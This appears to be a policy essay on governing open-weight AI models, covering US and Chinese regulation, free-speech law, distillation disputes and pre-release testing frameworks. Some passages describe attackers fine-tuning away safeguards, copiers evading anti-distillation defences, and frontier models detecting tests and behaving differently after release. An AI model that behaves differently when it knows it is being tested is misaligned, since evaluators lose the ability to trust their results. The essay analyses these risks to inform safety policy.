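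The American site would probably remove the model if officials asked. It would be harder for them to force the site to do so, because the export rules don't cover published weights. Commerce could put the laboratory on its Entity List, but the list legally restricts what people may supply to a company, such as chips, not what they download from it. If a listing cut off American access, as Axios suggested in July, it would be largely because American companies prefer not to deal with a listed firm.

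Commerce has a separate power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. That power might extend to American hosts of model weights. But a downloaded model keeps working without anything from the laboratory that trained it, while antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

The German company is the easiest to regulate. A national authority can inspect its system and order the company to fix or withdraw it if it presents a risk. The European Commission can also demand that a developer recall a general-purpose model from the European market, though for published weights this would mean little more than asking hosts to block European downloads.

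Together, the three governments could remove the model from nearly every lawful business. That would hardly reduce the danger, because the German engineers were not going to make a nerve agent, and someone who wanted to make one would keep the file. If the model is too dangerous to publish, only a decision before publication can help, and in this case that decision was China's.

The same measures would work much better if the researchers had instead found a backdoor, a hidden flaw that let a stranger read the company's files. The people at risk would then be the model's lawful users, who would want to know about the problem and would mostly obey an order to stop using it. Just Security cites reports that 10% of American businesses using open-source AI tools have found malicious code in their systems. How much a government can do after publication depends on whether the model endangers the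 people who run it or other people.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A government can only stop weights from being published by forbidding someone to publish them, which may be unconstitutional in the United States. The First Amendment limits governments' power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something rather than punishing them afterwards.

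The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, two of three appeals judges held that his source code, the text programmers write to make software, was speech. They struck down the licensing rule because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no quick way to get a judge's decision.

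The victory was less complete than people often suggest. The judges stressed that they weren't treating all software as speech. The full court then withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, before any new ruling, and the case ended without a binding precedent.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models are pure speech because they are models of human expression. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary.

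Rozenshtein has the better argument about the weights themselves, since nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers study weights and publish what they learn, so a ban on sharing weights would burden a more familiar kind of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

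A Chinese laboratory has no First Amendment rights in China, but its American users are protected by the First Amendment. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. An American researcher could cite that case against a ban on downloading Chinese weights, although a court might treat a model very differently from a pamphlet.

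Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections. This is a sensible precaution because the system is more likely to survive if courts later decide that weights are speech, and developers will have had some protection from arbitrary officials even if courts decide they aren't.

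The obvious precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and get a prompt ruling. Under a similar rule for weights, officials might have 30 days to examine a model, after which the developer could publish it unless the officials persuaded a judge to block publication. The letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026 came with no such protection. American judges already review classified evidence in private, so officials could go to court even if their evidence about weapons is secret.

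### What governments did after July 2026

Restrictions looked close when Kimi K3 came out. On July 24, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, and that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on its own open-weight models.

The American prediction had not come true by mid-October. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government had not listed any company over distillation, and that American businesses could still use Chinese models. The administration had also exempted open models from its voluntary August framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as applying to models made by American companies.

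In September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the bill as a sign of American anxiety.

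A draft bill that senators were negotiating the same month went further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the blocking power covered open models, the government could use it before the weights were published, the only stage when blocking works, though it could do little about a Chinese release.

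Two other proposals use the government's power as a buyer. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would have to remove such models from existing systems, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. They also couldn't buy software from an American company that relied on a restricted model.

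Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to ban models from a list of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai's GLM models). Zhou notes that it also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on both chambers' versions of the bill. Negotiators can change or drop one chamber's provisions at that stage.

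Buying rules raise few free-speech problems, because an agency that declines to buy a model doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. They can also affect foreign companies. Suppose the German company saves €400,000 a year by using the Chinese model but earns €600,000 a year in profit from software it sells to American agencies. Under the FIREWALL Act it would do better to switch models, even though no American law would forbid it to use the Chinese one. If it sold nothing to the US government, it would have no reason to switch.

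On October 16, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Commerce had taken almost the opposite position in June.

The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it wouldn't affect Kimi K3. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need permission before publishing a new model. That requirement would give China a regular chance to stop dangerous releases and a way to keep its best models at home. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies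 in advance until a final list takes effect. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4 despite the draft.

In August, Webster (2026) warned in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* against reading too much into Xi Jinping's support for open source in his July speech. Xi also called in that speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and Chinese regulations on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two.

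China also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep publishing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving the weights away, selling products around them and profiting from customers' dependence, and compares it to the one the Chinese company Huawei used for telephone networks.

### The dispute over distillation

The main American complaint about Kimi K3 was always that Moonshot had allegedly distilled Anthropic's Fable, not that it had published the weights. A developer could distill another company's model and keep the resulting model closed. A closed model's answers are most useful to someone copying it when they include its step-by-step reasoning.

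The law gives a closed developer only limited help. The developer's terms of service can forbid customers to train competing models, and a customer who opens accounts under false names may also be committing fraud. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who downloads K3 from a public site has made no such agreement with Anthropic. Copyright is also a weak remedy, because American courts require a human author and a chatbot's answer often has none.

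Anthropic has tried to stop distillation at the account instead. Zhou describes measures it announced in October 2026:

- Users can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning.
- A two-stage system looks for customers who are collecting answers in bulk.
- Suspected copiers get lower usage limits, lose their accounts, or pay for some requests that return nothing useful.

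Anthropic said that these measures cut the reasoning people could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It put the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that rate applies to customers and Anthropic has 300,000 business customers, the system could wrongly flag up to 300 of them. The company also admitted that it had lost revenue and might disrupt legitimate users.

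These defences mainly affect people who misuse accounts, but copiers can avoid them by moving to a less protected service. Anthropic asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences. David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to act immediately.

A government could also act against models produced by distillation, but such a rule could affect developers who never copied Anthropic. Much of the public web now contains text written by AI models, so a laboratory that trains on web pages will learn from Claude's and ChatGPT's answers without opening an account. Its model may imitate their style or call itself Claude, and an investigator could easily mistake this for evidence of deliberate copying.

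Many developers also build on other open models. If Moonshot copied Fable, the German company's fine-tuned version of K3 contains some of what Moonshot took, although the company did nothing wrong. Chae and colleagues found that the documents published with open models rarely list the other models used in training, so the company might not know.

Section 1651 would raise the same problem from the other direction, because its definition of derivative models includes those distilled from Chinese ones. Suppose an American start-up trains a model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, 100 billion of them (1%) from practice problems generated by Qwen. The model would contain none of Qwen's weights, but someone would still have to decide whether it was "substantially derived" from Qwen. The share of text is a poor guide, since a small set of good reasoning examples can matter more than a far larger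 number of ordinary web pages.

A cautious military supplier would probably avoid the model rather than argue. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act could then promote an American model that section 1651 had kept out of the Pentagon.

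## Testing before release

Section 1651 would sort models by where they came from. People who want neither free publication nor a ban would rather sort them by what they can do. In their view, developers should be free to publish most models, but should test the strongest ones first and hold back any that would give strangers a dangerous new ability. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the capabilities that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as guiding a novice through making a virus.
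2. Measure them as if the model's safeguards were gone.
3. Compare the results with a threshold.
4. Publish the weights, delay them, limit who gets them or keep them private.

The American start-up Thinking Machines went through these steps in 2026 with two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it first ran its own tests on weapons, hacking and other misuse. It then gave four outside organisations early access, and one of them looked for signs of scheming and sabotage. Finally, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, it trained versions of the models to obey harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than open models already available, so the company published the weights.

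The threshold in this case was whatever other developers had already published. Such a threshold rises with every stronger release, so risk can build up as it did in the example of ten small releases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, sets a different baseline. It excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't an AI model. This suggests that a developer couldn't justify releasing one open model by pointing to another.

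### The Concordia and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, published a much fuller version of this procedure. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adapts an earlier one by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab, which set red lines for unacceptable outcomes, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and yellow lines as early warnings. But many of the earlier framework's measures relied on the developer to vet users, filter requests or withdraw the model. The new framework keeps the lines and uses four dimensions to judge how close an open model comes to them.

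| Dimension | What it covers | What publishing the weights changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs, and under what rules and oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, unmonitored |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets the model at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards | Testers must include what a well-equipped attacker could add |
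| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too |

A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together create more danger than society can absorb. A model too dangerous to publish today might therefore be acceptable once every DNA supplier screens its orders.

Concordia and Z.ai divide possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer. These groups can help each other. For example, a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. Testers should therefore assume that the least capable attackers will have a model modified by the most capable ones.

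The framework asks for an overall judgment and has no formula, but a simple one shows why an open model should face a lower threshold. Let *n* be the number of people who try to cause a disaster each year, *q* the share of them who get the model's full help, *c* the chance that this help makes an attempt succeed, and *r* the share of those attacks that society stops. The expected number of disasters a year is

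*nqc*(1 − *r*)

Suppose that 20 people attempt an attack each year, society stops half of the attacks, and a government will accept at most 0.01 disasters a year. If a closed developer's filters and account checks stop nine attackers in ten, *q* is 0.1 and *c* can be as high as 1%. With an open model, *q* is 1, so *c* can't exceed 0.1%. If society stopped 90% of attacks instead, the limit for the open model would rise to 0.5%.

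These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how well closed models' safeguards work. If the safeguards stopped only half of attackers, the threshold for open models would be half that for closed ones, rather than a tenth. Anyone who thinks closed models are easy to jailbreak has a good reason to want the two thresholds close together.

After the tests, the developer puts the model in one of three zones:

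- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered to be harmful. The developer publishes the weights with documentation.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, offers it through its own service, or gives it only to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line, and the developer suspends the release.

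Stronger models need more testing. One that surpassed the best closed models would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well behind them would need only a simplified evaluation. The developer should test again after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use. It should also review periodically whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk.

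Z.ai followed something like the yellow procedure with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more users access through its service and finally released the weights. Z.ai gives no test results in the framework and doesn't say what would have made it stop the release. The developer also decides which zone its model belongs in, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had chosen wrongly because the framework has no numerical thresholds.

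### Two other versions

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already proposed tiers of access, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet the people who use their records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting its weights.

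Verified access depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A sandbox avoids this risk, but a hospital that uses one is again dependent on a supplier that can cut off its access.

Özcan and colleagues object to letting each company set its own rules. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous if used by someone trying to make a weapon. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to check. Özcan and colleagues want public bodies such as AISI to develop the thresholds and testing methods.

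In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed compulsory testing for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending criterion would cover a rich company that gives its models away. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could act if a developer skipped the required steps, if its evaluator wasn't independent or lacked time or access, or if its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

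| | Concordia and Z.ai | Özcan and colleagues | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Open-weight models near the frontier | Advanced open-weight models | Open and closed models from large developers |
| Who judges the risk | The developer, with outside audits of the strongest models | The developer, using standards from public institutes | The developer and an independent evaluator, with an agency above them |
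| If the risk is too high | Staged release, vetted access or suspension | Verified access or a sandbox | Fines, a block on further releases or limits on use |

The June proposal suits closed models better than open ones. Its evaluators would review a risk report that each developer publishes every six months, so people could have been downloading an open model for months before an evaluator examined it. Fines and limits on use can't bring back published weights. In his July reply to the industry letter, Amodei asked for tests before release, which open models need.

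### Protections that might survive release

A developer wouldn't need to restrict access if it could publish a model that lacked the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove the ability, because the knowledge is still in the weights. Most "unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, don't remove it either. Concordia and Z.ai cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

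Leaving the dangerous material out of training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In a milder version, a small AI model read some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

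The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on the dangerous topics and about as well on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. Filtering still gave substantial protection, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning used harmless encyclopedia text.

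However, this attack was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. By contrast, OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Adding a second protection helped against this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the material with a search tool may not need much help from the model.

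Results from other models are mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut an Anthropic model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, without reducing its useful abilities. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. It concludes that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and poorly for narrow topics or general behaviour such as rudeness.

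Filtering training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily infer. Hacking skill may come with general programming ability, which is one possible reason Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking data had so little effect.

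Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this by storing each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model, called a module. Training on virology, for instance, mostly changes the virology module. A developer could later delete that module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model for vetted laboratories.

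In a test with virology, hacking, nuclear physics and specialised programming, deleting the modules for these subjects removed the knowledge nearly as well as filtering the training data did. The remaining model also held up well against malicious fine-tuning. Because a developer can keep or delete each module, one training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version.

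The largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text in each subject, rather than what someone could do with the models' help. They also found that larger models kept more of the removed knowledge in absolute terms, but fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used the method in its Claude models, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

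For now, a filtered or modular model still needs testing, but it should be judged on its own results because it might pass where an ordinary model would fail.

### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a government forbids publishing any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous biology. A developer's model scores 44, and 47 after testers remove its refusals and fine-tune it, so the developer publishes it. Six months later, other people with better training data and tools have raised its score to 52.

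The developer can't recall the model, and re-testing helps only if someone has both a duty to do it and the power to act on the result. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by counting later training together with the original run. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations is below the bill's threshold of 10^26, but a company that added 10^25 more would cross it. However, the bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so the strangers in this example would be exempt.

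The original test therefore needs a safety margin. If earlier open models gained up to eight points in the year after their release, the government could forbid publication at a score of 42 instead of 50. But if the best open models improve by a point a month, an eight-point margin would start blocking them eight months sooner, and hospitals and start-ups that wanted those models would have to do without them.

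Staged release could show how big the margin needs to be. Thinking Machines sells a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's computers without receiving the weights. If outsiders spent two months trying to improve a model this way, the developer would see roughly how much they could improve it while it could still decide not to release the weights. The developer would learn less about attackers, who would probably hide their best methods until the weights were public. Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

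### A developer that nobody requires to test

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 34 days before AISI reported that the model matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. The British and American test results for Kimi K3 came out before its weights, but the testers could not have stopped either release.

A national test can also block a model whose abilities are already available from another country. If an American test had blocked Amazon's Ergo because of an ability that the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro already had, it would have deprived American businesses of a model while barely hindering attackers. A national test is useful mainly when that country's developers are ahead or when other countries apply a similar test.

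In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei suggested that China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would also suffer from an attack. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States needs strong open models of its own before it can negotiate. Otherwise the United States would give up nothing by proposing to restrict such models, and China might see the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

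Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would reward developers for passing a test without forbidding anyone to publish. He also proposes that the United States share new safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer may stage a release voluntarily. But if Z.ai waits two months and Moonshot doesn't, Moonshot may win the users. Voluntary testing will probably last only while developers lose little by waiting, or until the Chinese government makes all its developers wait, which its draft export controls could allow it to do.

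### Arbitrary thresholds and missed abilities

Supporters of open weights worry that whoever sets the threshold will decide what everyone else may publish. Fortune (2026) reported that one critic, Baker, accused Anthropic of a vision in which only it and the US government decide who can use very powerful AI. Anthropic's June proposal includes possible limits on the agency's power. The agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and might need to go to court for every penalty. These limits would make favouritism harder, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

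Any threshold will misclassify some models. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 52, and a test is typically off by two points in either direction (a standard deviation of 2). If models must score below 50 to pass, a model with a true score of 52 has a 16% chance of passing. Lowering the threshold to 48 cuts that chance to about 2%, but a harmless model with a true score of 49 then has a 69% chance of failing, up from 31%. Choosing between those errors is a political decision about how much risk to accept, and a legislature should make it openly rather than leave it to the testers.

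People who fear open weights make the opposite complaint, that tests miss abilities people discover later. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to OpenAI's proposed federal rules because they rely on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". Frontier models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested, according to Concordia and Z.ai, so a model might behave differently after release. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a fail. A model that guides testers through a dangerous task has that ability, but if it doesn't guide them, the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

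More time would help testers. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner warns that they will be under pressure to rush a check that holds up a release. She suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. This would also cover unreleased models, which staff could misuse or thieves could steal. For open weights, a quarterly schedule would also need a rule that developers can't publish a model until it has been assessed.

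### Who should run the tests

The developer knows its model best and already has the computers to run it, but it also wants to publish it. An outside evaluator removes this conflict of interest only if the developer can't choose among evaluators. Suppose a model should fail, and each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of failing it. A developer that can try three evaluators and report only the best result will pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8^3), compared with 20% if it can try only one. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that an agency rate the evaluators and assign good ones at random, and that the industry pay them through a common fund.

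The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a reason to be strict, because the Commerce Department would license them and could revoke a licence if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. An evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But these reviews would apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which would leave out most start-ups that publish weights.

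Evaluators of open models need more access than evaluators of closed ones, because they have to alter the weights to test what an attacker could make the model do. Altering the weights is expensive for a model as large as Kimi K3. Giving evaluators this access is also risky, since a leak would make the model public before anyone had decided whether it was safe. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to meet security standards that match their level of access.

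Government institutes are best placed to test models for biological weapons risks, because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, then turn the secret findings into guidance that other countries can use. The institutes have different priorities, however. Britain's concentrates on frontier models, while Singapore's appears to focus more on particular applications.

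A government that runs the tests shouldn't also have the final say on publication, given how the Commerce Department used its power in June 2026. It would be reasonable for the developer to test first, a randomly assigned evaluator to repeat the worst-case tests, and a government institute to run the biology tests. If the model failed and the developer still wanted to publish, officials would have to go to court promptly, as film censors must under *Freedman v. Maryland*.
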